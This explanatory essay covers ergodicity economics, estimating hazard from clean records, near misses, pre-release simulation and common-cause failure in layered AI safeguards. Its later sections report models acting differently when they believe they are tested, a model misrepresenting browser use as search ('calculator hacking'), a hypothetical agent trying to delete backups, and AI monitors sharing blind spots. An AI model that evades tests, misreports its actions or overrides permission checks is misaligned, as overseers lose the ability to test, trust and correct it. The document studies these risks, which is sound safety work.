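The ticket is worth buying when g is positive. By this formula, a player with $100 should pay up to about $4.36, and a player with a million dollars up to about $11. Bernoulli's approach, as economists usually present it, leads to the same formula, but there the logarithm describes how the player feels about money. Peters uses the logarithm to describe how wealth accumulates, so a square root could not replace it.

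### Does anyone have to maximise growth?

Peters and Gell-Mann concluded that rationality should be defined as maximising the time-average growth of wealth, which would make utility functions unnecessary. Many economists object to this definition, but few would recommend playing Peters's game.

In expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, a utility function assigns a value to each outcome, and a person chooses the option with the highest average value. If each extra dollar adds less value than the one before, the person is cautious. Someone with logarithmic utility would turn down Peters's coin toss. So would someone with Cramer's square-root utility, but only narrowly, because the average of √1.5 and √0.6 is 0.9997, just below the value of 1 from not betting. The gamble therefore refutes the rule of maximising expected money, which economists gave up centuries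 ago.

But a curved utility function does not always prevent ruin. Someone with square-root utility would accept the venture with a 5 per cent chance of ending, because 0.95 × √1.2 is about 1.04, which is more than 1. They would keep accepting it every round until they lost everything. Under expected utility theory, each person decides how bad ruin is, and logarithmic utility makes it infinitely bad.

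*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) denies that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity. The theory compares probability distributions over possible outcomes, without assuming that those outcomes all happen in parallel worlds, and it applies just as well to a decision that one person makes once.

They also show that following a growth rule can lead to a very bad choice. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds. The first divides their wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves them with a thousandth of a cent. The second multiplies their wealth by 10 every round, except that each round carries a one in 10,000 chance of losing practically everything. The second gives them a better than 99.9 per cent chance of ending up with $10 million. But that loss is so extreme (it multiplies wealth by 10 to the power of −200,000)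 that the second process has a lower average growth rate, so someone maximising that rate would choose the first.

The growth rate describes what would happen if the second process went on long enough. The disaster would more likely than not occur within about 7,000 rounds. But the growth rate is a poor guide to what anyone will have after three rounds.

Paul Samuelson made a related argument in the 1960s. A colleague had refused a coin toss that would win $200 or lose $100, but was willing to accept a hundred such tosses in a row, where the chance of losing money overall is less than one in 2,000. Samuelson showed that this is inconsistent for anyone who would refuse the single toss at every level of wealth they might reach along the way. Whatever happens in the first 99 tosses, that person would rather skip the hundredth, so they prefer 99 tosses to 100. By the same reasoning they prefer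 98 to 99, and so on down to none. The colleague may still have had a good reason, because the condition is demanding. Someone with logarithmic utility, for example, would refuse the toss only if they had less than $200. But a near certainty of coming out ahead is not enough to decide whether to play, because people may also care about how much they could lose in the unlikely cases.

The same disagreement appears in investment. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, considers an investor who splits their money between a risky fund and a safe account. To maximise long-run growth, the investor should put a share (μ − r)/σ² of their money in the fund, where μ is the fund's expected return, σ its volatility and r the safe return. If the fund returns 7 per cent with a volatility of 16 per cent, and the safe account pays 2 per cent, this share is 195 per cent, so the investor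 would have to borrow almost as much as they own and put everything in the fund.

Under a common family of utility functions, the best share is the same number divided by γ, a measure of the investor's risk aversion. Logarithmic utility corresponds to γ = 1. If γ is 4, the share falls to 49 per cent. The length of the investment does not appear in either formula, so a cautious investor has no reason to switch to the growth-maximising share just because they plan to invest for 50 years. In a 1974 paper that Toda quotes, Samuelson and Robert Merton rejected the hope that maximising growth would give "an asymptotically exact criterion for rational action".

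Toda calls the programme pseudoscience because it makes so few testable predictions, although he accepts that the investment rule is a testable prediction. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, are less dismissive, but they regard the programme as traditional growth maximisation with a new metaphysical justification. They think no general theory of decisions under uncertainty can leave out psychology.

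### Peters's replies

Samuelson also objected that the time argument matters only if someone can play forever. Peters (2011) later raised a similar objection to the ensemble average, which requires an unlimited number of parallel worlds when we have exactly one. Real time, though finite, can be long. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks expected wealth needs no justification, but not to Doctor and colleagues, who use average utility to rank options and don't expect anyone to receive it.

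He replies that there are hardly any single decisions. Peters and Gell-Mann point out that we cannot bet our house again after losing it, so every gamble affects which ones we can take later. They concede that their methods produce "little insight" into a bet with no future after it.

Part of the argument is about how people behave. Peters has cited an experiment by Meder and colleagues in which people made hundreds of choices between gambles. In one part the gambles added or subtracted fixed sums, and in the other they multiplied the player's money. People were more cautious in the second part, as Peters's theory predicts. Doctor and colleagues think this could have happened because multiplication is harder to judge, and people tend to avoid odds they can't work out. They add that the game was never fully multiplicative, because only 10 of the 312 rounds in each part counted towards the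 payment and the experimenters capped the final amount at about $560. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), in their *Reply* to Ford and Kay, still point to recent laboratory experiments in which ergodicity economics and expected utility theory make different predictions.

Kendiukhov (2024), in *Risk Aversion in Non-Ergodic Systems*, explored why such caution might evolve. In the simulation, 1,000 agents predicted the growth of Peters's gamble from their own beliefs about the odds, and only the ten most accurate produced the next generation. The agents came to act as if the chance of heads were about 39 per cent. When Kendiukhov added a chance of losing everything, they became far more pessimistic. But each test compared the agents' predictions with a single history of 1,000 rounds, so the simulation was set up to reward them for predicting the time average.

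Even if people do follow growth rates, that would not show that they should. A person may reasonably want to spend money while their children are young, or prefer a smaller, safer fortune to a faster-growing one. The London Mathematical Laboratory's *Ergodicity Economics* claims that the approach offers an interpretation of expected utility theory and one possible explanation of where curved utility functions come from. This claim is more modest than the 2014 paper's and much easier to accept.

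### Whose average, and whose history?

For AI, the more useful part of Peters's work is his account of when an ensemble average is relevant to the people taking the risk. He says it is relevant when it equals the time average, or when many participants take independent risks and share the results.

Sharing can make wealth grow over time even with the original coin toss. Suppose two players each toss their own coin and split their combined money equally after every round. Each player's wealth then shrinks by only about 0.2 per cent a round over time. With three players it grows by 1.6 per cent, and with ten it grows by about 4 per cent, which is close to the ensemble average. Wand and colleagues found a similar benefit in a simulation in which agents with risky wealth could insure their neighbours. Sharing helps the coin-toss players only because their coins are independent. If one coin decides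 the result for everyone, ten players who share their money lose 5.1 per cent a round, just as one player does.

An investor in AI companies may have a real ensemble of this kind. Suppose a fund owns a thousand independent start-ups, and in each round every surviving start-up has a 5 per cent chance of going bankrupt and otherwise grows by 20 per cent. After 50 rounds only about 77 are left, but the fund is worth about 700 times what it was, so it can absorb the bankruptcies. A country can benefit in much the same way, and Peters thinks it is sensible for a country seeking growth to encourage risks that occasionally bankrupt companies.

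An investor can't rely on the surviving companies to make up for the failures if one company's failure can also end the society around it, because no companies would survive. Suppose that each of the thousand companies, besides its risk of bankruptcy, has a one in 100,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that nobody recovers from. This would add little to a company's existing 5 per cent chance of failing, but society would face an almost 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. Adding more companies would spread the investor's risk more widely but make a catastrophe more likely.

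A developer can reasonably treat a failed release as one bad result among many when the damage stays with the product or the company. But when the damage could spread to everyone, averaging the failure with other results is misleading, because society might not be able to recover and try again.

### Where a growth rule gives no answer

The growth rate has serious limits as a guide to ruinous risks. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any option with a chance of losing everything, however small, has an average growth rate of minus infinity. Peters accepts that choosing by growth rate discourages every gamble that could end in bankruptcy. But this method gives a one in a billion chance of ruin the same score as an even chance. Doing nothing also scores minus infinity, since an asteroid could still destroy everything. Nassim Taleb and his co-authors have based a precautionary rule on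 the difference between ruin and ordinary harm, and they too need some way to decide which small risks matter.

One possible repair is to choose the option with the lowest chance of ruin and consider growth only to break ties. This at least produces a ranking, but it would require people to give up any benefit, however large, for the slightest gain in safety. The alternative is to treat ruin as extremely but not infinitely bad. People can then weigh a lower chance of ruin against medical advances or higher incomes, but they have to decide how much worse ruin is than other losses, which is the sort of value judgement Peters hoped to avoid.

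Whether the gamble is worth taking also depends on how much the upside is worth. The venture with a 5 per cent hazard looks very good on average because its few survivors are 9,100 times richer. For an investor, 9,100 times as much money may be almost 9,100 times as good, at least if they plan to give it away. It is much less obvious that a civilisation 9,100 times richer would be 9,100 times as good, or that the chance of one would make up for a 92 per cent chance of having no civilisation at all. Someone who believes this can accept the venture without making a mathematical mistake, so anyone who disagrees has to argue about what the outcomes are worth.

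If a company could train one dangerous system and then stop forever, the relevant facts would be the chance of ruin, how bad it would be, and what people stood to gain. The time average, or long-run growth rate, would add nothing. But AI developers usually intend to repeat the process. If they look at each release separately, they may accept a small chance of ruin every time without considering whether the total risk is acceptable.

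## What does a long run without disaster prove?

To add up the risk over many releases, a developer needs to know the hazard of a single one. The obvious evidence is the record so far. If none of a company's 100 releases was ruinous, the hazard is probably not very high, but it could still be higher than most people would guess.

### The rule of three

Suppose every release has the same hazard p. The chance of n clean releases in a row is then (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The value of p at which it reaches 5 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound on the hazard. If the true hazard were any higher, a run this clean would happen less than one time in 20. To find the bound, we solve

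(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 100 clean releases, the hazard could still be as high as about 3 per cent per release, according to the rule of three. At that rate, ruin is more likely than not within the next 23 releases. Lowering the upper bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean releases.

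The bound is an upper limit, not a best guess. A hazard of 3 per cent would be rather surprising after 100 clean releases, but much lower hazards are hard to tell apart. A 1 per cent hazard would produce such a record 37 per cent of the time and a 0.1 per cent hazard 90 per cent of the time, so the record is only about 2.5 times as likely under the lower hazard.

NASA's space shuttle flew 24 missions safely before Challenger broke apart in January 1986. By the rule of three, those flights were too few to rule out a chance of disaster of about 12 per cent per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the disaster, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100. The 24 safe flights were consistent with both estimates. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

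### What people believed beforehand

The rule of three ignores everything except the record. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, meaning what someone believed before seeing the record, and updates it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did this for a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. If the observer starts in something like complete ignorance, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

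t₀/(t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. A thousand clean hours therefore leave an even chance of a failure in the next thousand.

People are rarely that ignorant, and their priors can matter more than the record. Suppose two people agree that the hazard of a release is either 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. The optimist thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the higher figure is right, and the pessimist thinks there is a 90 per cent chance. After 100 clean releases, the optimist's estimate falls to 4 per cent and the pessimist's to 77 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but they still disagree about whether the next release is acceptable. They would practically agree after 1,000 clean releases, but no developer will make that many major releases.

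Littlewood and Strigini give a more extreme example. If a system needs a median time to failure of a million hours and its makers can test it for only a thousand, they essentially have to believe it meets that requirement before they start testing. Bridge engineers can base such a belief on well-tested theory and on building the bridge stronger than it needs to be. Software engineers have less basis for it, because programs tend to fail on particular combinations of events rather than under a measurable load.

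### Whether the trials are comparable

Both calculations treat each trial as a repeat of the same gamble. This assumption is generous for software. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are, and even a single program can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another.

Patching further weakens the evidence from a long run without disaster. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no upper limit to the damage a bad repair can do. They saw no way to become confident in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards without trouble. A developer who patches a system therefore can't simply count its whole clean record as evidence that the patched version is safe, and can count even less of it if the next system is much more capable.

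Counting conversations instead of releases can make a safety record look stronger than it is. If the danger depends on something the whole release shares, such as a goal the model picked up in training and would act on only in unusual circumstances, a billion harmless conversations may amount to little more than one trial. The rule of three would give an upper bound of three disasters per billion conversations, but only if the conversations were independent trials.

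### How much testing would be enough?

Engineers ran into these limits long before chatbots existed. Civil aircraft rules required fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight, but it was hard to show that any program met that standard. Littlewood and Strigini thought the standard reasonable, since 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure.

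Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would have to run a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight before they saw it fail. With one copy, it would take about 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would take 114 years, and one failure is far too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

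Finding and fixing bugs does not solve this problem. One program that Butler and Finelli examined failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same slowdown in a military-style command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing made failures only 3.6 times rarer.

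Littlewood and Strigini thought their basic message still held when they looked back on it in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but people then had to worry about whether the simulation was realistic and would recognise a wrong answer. They also denied having set any fixed limit on what testing can prove, since the limit depends on the system and on what else people know about it.

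Driverless cars have a less demanding target, because human drivers are not that safe. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a test fleet would have to drive to show that it could match or beat this rate. The times are for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

| What the test should show, with 95 per cent confidence | Miles | Years |
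|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 |
| The death rate to within 20 per cent, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 |
| The death rate is 20 per cent below the human rate | 11 billion | 500 |

The first row uses the rule of three, since three divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. The second requires about 96 deaths, and estimating any failure rate that precisely requires observing about the same number of failures, however rare the failures are.

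One objection is that people already know something about a car before they put it on the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, says it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had. But it also says that strong claims remain hard to prove.

The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) has since covered a similar distance, with more than 220 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of March 2026. At 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in early July. It reports 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. This figure combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't measure the death rate separately, and Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Still, it is good evidence. Waymo could collect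 it by carrying passengers because society can survive a car crash and study it, but nobody could measure the rate of ruinous AI failures that way.

### Records that only survivors can keep

Ruin also raises a stranger problem, because it leaves nobody to write it down. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the result an "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper about asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural threats. Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, with probability P. If it happens, there is a probability Q that anyone is around later to look back on it, and if it doesn't, there certainly will be someone. Among the histories that contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in the past is

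PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

If P and Q are both 10 per cent, this share is 1.1 per cent. Observers who took their own past as a fair sample would underestimate the danger by a factor of about nine. If Q is zero, no observer has a disaster in their past, however large P is.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees, arguing in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that our inability to find such a catastrophe in our past does not bias our estimates as survivorship bias would. To see why, imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, half with a 10 per cent chance of being wiped out each century and half with a 0.1 per cent chance. After 50 centuries, about three of the dangerous planets and 476 of the safer ones still have people on them. All of these planets have a clean record, but more than 99 per cent of them are the safer kind, so their inhabitants would be right to find the record reassuring.

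The question gets harder if all the planets share one unknown hazard. Someone will almost certainly survive whether the hazard is 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, so the fact that somebody survived is nearly useless as evidence of which it is. But any particular planet is about 185 times more likely to survive at 0.1 per cent than at 10 per cent. The dispute is therefore partly about whether our evidence is "somebody survived" or "we survived". The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives because a whole firing squad misses. It seems much more sensible for the prisoner to suspect that they meant to miss than to dismiss the question because nobody dead would be asking it.

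Thomas's side looks stronger for AI than for asteroids. People were alive before the first release and could have predicted that a 10 per cent hazard per release would probably ruin them within seven releases. If they survive all seven, they have some evidence that the hazard is lower. Nobody was around to make a prediction before the long run of asteroid impacts that preceded humanity.

Even without bias, survivors can never collect the 96 failures that a precise estimate would need, because their records never include a ruinous failure.

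### Near misses

People survive near misses and can study them. If we know how often near misses happen and how likely each one was to end in ruin, we can multiply the two to estimate the hazard. For example, if 100 releases produced ten near misses, and each near miss had a 10 per cent chance of ending in ruin, the estimated hazard would be 1 per cent per release.

Counting near misses is not enough, though. If all ten ended harmlessly, the chance of a near miss turning ruinous could still be as high as 26 per cent, which gives a hazard of up to 2.6 per cent per release, barely below the earlier 3 per cent. Near misses are useful because engineers can study the last step separately, by running thousands of tests on the safeguard that prevented disaster.

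People often take a near miss as proof that the system is safe. Before the Challenger disaster, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. On one flight, it eroded a seal a third of the way through, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that something was wrong. In experiments by the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than people who didn't.

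A near miss can be reassuring if a safeguard worked as its designers intended and had plenty of margin. Suppose an AI agent tries to delete a company's backups and fails. The company has learned that the agent is dangerous. If the attempt failed because a permission check blocked it, rather than because the agent mistyped the command, the company has also learned that the check works.

### Rehearsing a release

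Developers can also get more trials by running them before release, when failures do no harm. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one method. Staff take recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and delete the old model's last answer. The new model then writes its own. An automated grader counts how often the answers show each kind of misbehaviour, and the company uses those rates to predict what will happen after release.

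OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its predictions of misbehaviour rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. For example, if the true rate was 10 in 100,000 answers, a typical prediction was 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the method can predict which kinds of misbehaviour will become more common and which less. For kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent). OpenAI's usual test, made of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 (54 per cent). The gap is large, but the sample is small. Across all kinds of misbehaviour that changed that much, the simulation was right 84 per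 cent of the time.

The method did less well against a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no better overall. Among the 11 kinds whose rate really changed, it was more accurate for 8. OpenAI describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as preregistered, and Williams and colleagues explain that the team revised them after the model's release but before looking at the results.

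The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers from GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can probably reduce. They also found, but only afterwards, that the method would have caught calculator hacking before the release of the model that introduced it.

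### Why rehearsals miss rare faults

A fault that appears in 50 of every 100,000 answers will show up about 500 times in a million replayed conversations, enough for a good estimate. A fault that appears once in ten million has less than a 10 per cent chance of showing up. If it doesn't, then by the rule of three its rate could still be as high as three per million, or 3,000 in a billion real conversations. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

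New kinds of fault are even harder to rule out, because somebody has to notice them before anyone can count them. When Williams and colleagues looked for unfamiliar misbehaviour in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, they assumed that a new kind had to appear at least ten times for their search to find it reliably. They could therefore rule out only new kinds more common than about one in 35,000 conversations, and only if the search worked as well as they assumed.

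Testers can improve their chances of finding a failure by replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. But they have to know roughly which conversations those are. Old conversations also contain few situations in which a new model could use an ability that earlier models lacked.

### When the model knows it is a test

A test is a useful trial only if the model behaves as it would in real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from every group of ordinary tests as tests, often because of giveaways such as exam-style questions. It also labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and, in OpenAI's figures, 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests, so the replays passed for real use about as often as real conversations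 did.

Models can spot a test when asked, but they also think about being tested unprompted. In 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of cases in tests of whether GPT-5.2 would scheme or cheat, depending on the test, its written reasoning mentioned that someone was testing its alignment. In real conversations the figure was 0.018 per cent.

There is also evidence that recognizing a test changes how models behave. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when they believed they were being tested than when they believed they were not. The same year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more in some tests when researchers suppressed its internal signals that a situation was artificial.

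Replaying real conversations helps with this problem, but mainly for everyday faults, because ordinary chats rarely give a model the chance to do something catastrophic. To find out what it would do with such a chance, testers usually have to invent the situation, and invented situations are the easiest for models to recognise as tests.

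## What changes when many AI systems can fail at once?

Suppose 1,000 hospitals, banks and other organisations each start using an AI system with a 1 per cent chance of failing badly during the year. If the failures are independent, about ten systems will fail, and the chance of more than 30 failures is below one in ten million. Everyone else can keep working, help with the repairs and learn from what went wrong. If all 1,000 systems instead share a single fault, there is a 99 per cent chance that none fails and a 1 per cent chance that all do.

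The average number of failures across the 1,000 systems is ten in both cases, but a shared fault raises the chance of losing every system at once from practically zero to 1 per cent. It also gives people less warning. If failures are independent, the chance of a year without any is about one in 23,000, so people would almost certainly find out that the systems can fail. If the systems share a fault, the year will probably pass without a failure, and people will learn little more from 1,000 clean records than from one.

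### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems or safeguards fail together because they share a fault. This matters for AI partly because developers rely on layers of protection. They might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers and have a second model monitor what it does. If each safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1 per cent of the time.

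The nuclear industry was early to study what happens when failures are not independent, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline to an American reactor safety study of 1975. The simplest method is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each component's failures comes from a common cause and that the rest happen separately. When the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains. If each of n safeguards fails with probability q, the chance that they all fail is about

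βq + ((1 − β)q)^n

With three safeguards, a q of 0.1 and a β of 0.1, the probability that all three fail is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.1 per cent. If the safeguards were independent, it would be 0.1 per cent, roughly eleven times lower.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 10% of failures are shared | All fail, if 30% are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
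| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

Adding safeguards beyond the second or third barely lowers the chance of total failure, because the common cause makes them all fail together. Halving each safeguard's chance of failure would cut the chance of total failure to an eighth if there were three independent safeguards, but with a β of 0.1 it only cuts it roughly in half.

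According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, the beta-factor model became the usual choice in safety engineering because IEC 61508, an international standard, covers it. The model is rather crude, since it assumes that a common cause disables either every component or none. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk assessments for commercial nuclear plants now mostly use more detailed models. These can include causes that disable only some components, such as two pumps out of four.

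For AI, the bigger difficulty is estimating β. Nuclear engineers can do this from long records of failed pumps and valves. AI developers have no such record for safeguards against rare disasters, but researchers have measured how often separately built programs and language models make the same mistakes.

### Programs written separately

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program from the same specification. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers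 ran it on a million more.

Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9 per cent of the tests, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half the faults appeared in more than one program, and many of the shared ones were subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. Copying is unlikely, because the students had been told not to discuss the project and programs from different universities shared faults. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, or that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave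 the common ones. They studied versions of only one small program, and they did not conclude that voting is useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 115. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

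Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the worst group failed only 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst program. But the groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, very close to that maximum, because voting had removed the unusual mistakes but left a shared one almost untouched.

### Language models that agree when they are wrong

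Language models from different companies can make the same mistakes, which limits how well they can check one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often than others did, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

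Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer can fool people too. The agreement also measures which wrong answer the models choose, not how often they are wrong at the same time.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a broader measure. Two accurate models agree on most answers simply because both are usually right, so the measure removes the agreement that chance would produce:

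similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. They measured similarity on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time on questions with four options should agree on about 81 per cent of the answers by chance, so if they agree on 91 per cent, their similarity is about 0.5. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the pattern. In a separate experiment, models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. If the trend continues, developers will rely more on AI to check AI just as the checkers become more likely to miss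 the same things. However, all the models were available by early 2025, and the correlation does not show that greater ability causes greater similarity.

Later studies also found that adding more models helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, though independent judges with the same error rates would be expected to do this less than once. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

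k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges provided about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more similar judges could never raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. Some of the items are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with most people may be reasonable, but Kohli found much the same number of effective votes on a different task.

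*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result in a test of legal knowledge. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98 per cent, but voting did not reliably select the correct answer.

To see what this means for safeguards, suppose two checkers have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept the same false claim as

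p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If both error rates are 10 per cent and ρ is 0.3, the chance that both systems fail is 3.7 per cent. In the beta-factor model, a β of 0.3 gives 3.5 per cent, so β and ρ have nearly the same effect here. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read 15 models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. A checker from another family may be more independent but less accurate.

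Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the chance that all the models fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* examined 67 models and found that, on open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions, they were all wrong together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as estimates based on pairwise correlation suggested.

These results suggest that the 10 per cent in the first example is optimistic for language models that check each other, though it may be reasonable for safeguards that work in different ways. For instance, a permission check that stops an agent from deleting files does not depend on a model judging the agent correctly.

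### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a file of new detection rules to Windows computers running its software. The file was available for 78 minutes, and more than eight million devices crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. One of the new rules needed 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing one.

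CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how this fault got through several layers of testing. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st piece of information, so the program had never needed to read it. The tests used the same setting, and the tool that checked new files was written on the assumption that all 21 pieces would be there, so none of the checks tested for the fault. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) acknowledges that the company also trusted the file partly because four earlier releases of the same kind had worked, but those releases could not have exposed the fault.

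CrowdStrike already released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released detection rules without these stages. If the company had first sent the file to 1 per cent of the eight million machines that crashed, about 80,000 would have gone down. The crashes began almost immediately, so staff would probably have noticed in time to stop the file reaching the rest. CrowdStrike has since added stages for detection rules too. Mac and Linux computers kept working.

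### The PHP flaws

Around 70 per cent of websites run on the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two serious flaws that were more than a decade old. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers had found several worrying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they seemed impossible to exploit. In early August 2026 the security company Calif used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to develop an attack that could take control of servers. Pearlman (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that a small group then spent about ten weeks secretly preparing a fix, which changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code.

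Details leaked the day before the patches came out, and Calif accidentally published a video of its working attack. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that the first attempted attacks came on 17 October, four days before the patches, and that many more began soon after the release. Kelly (2026) reports in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* that security agencies told website operators to install the patch immediately or take their systems offline.

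Whittaker concluded that the world had largely avoided a wave of mass hacking. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether there had been a real emergency or an overreaction. It is hard to tell afterwards, because a successful response to a real emergency also leaves few victims.

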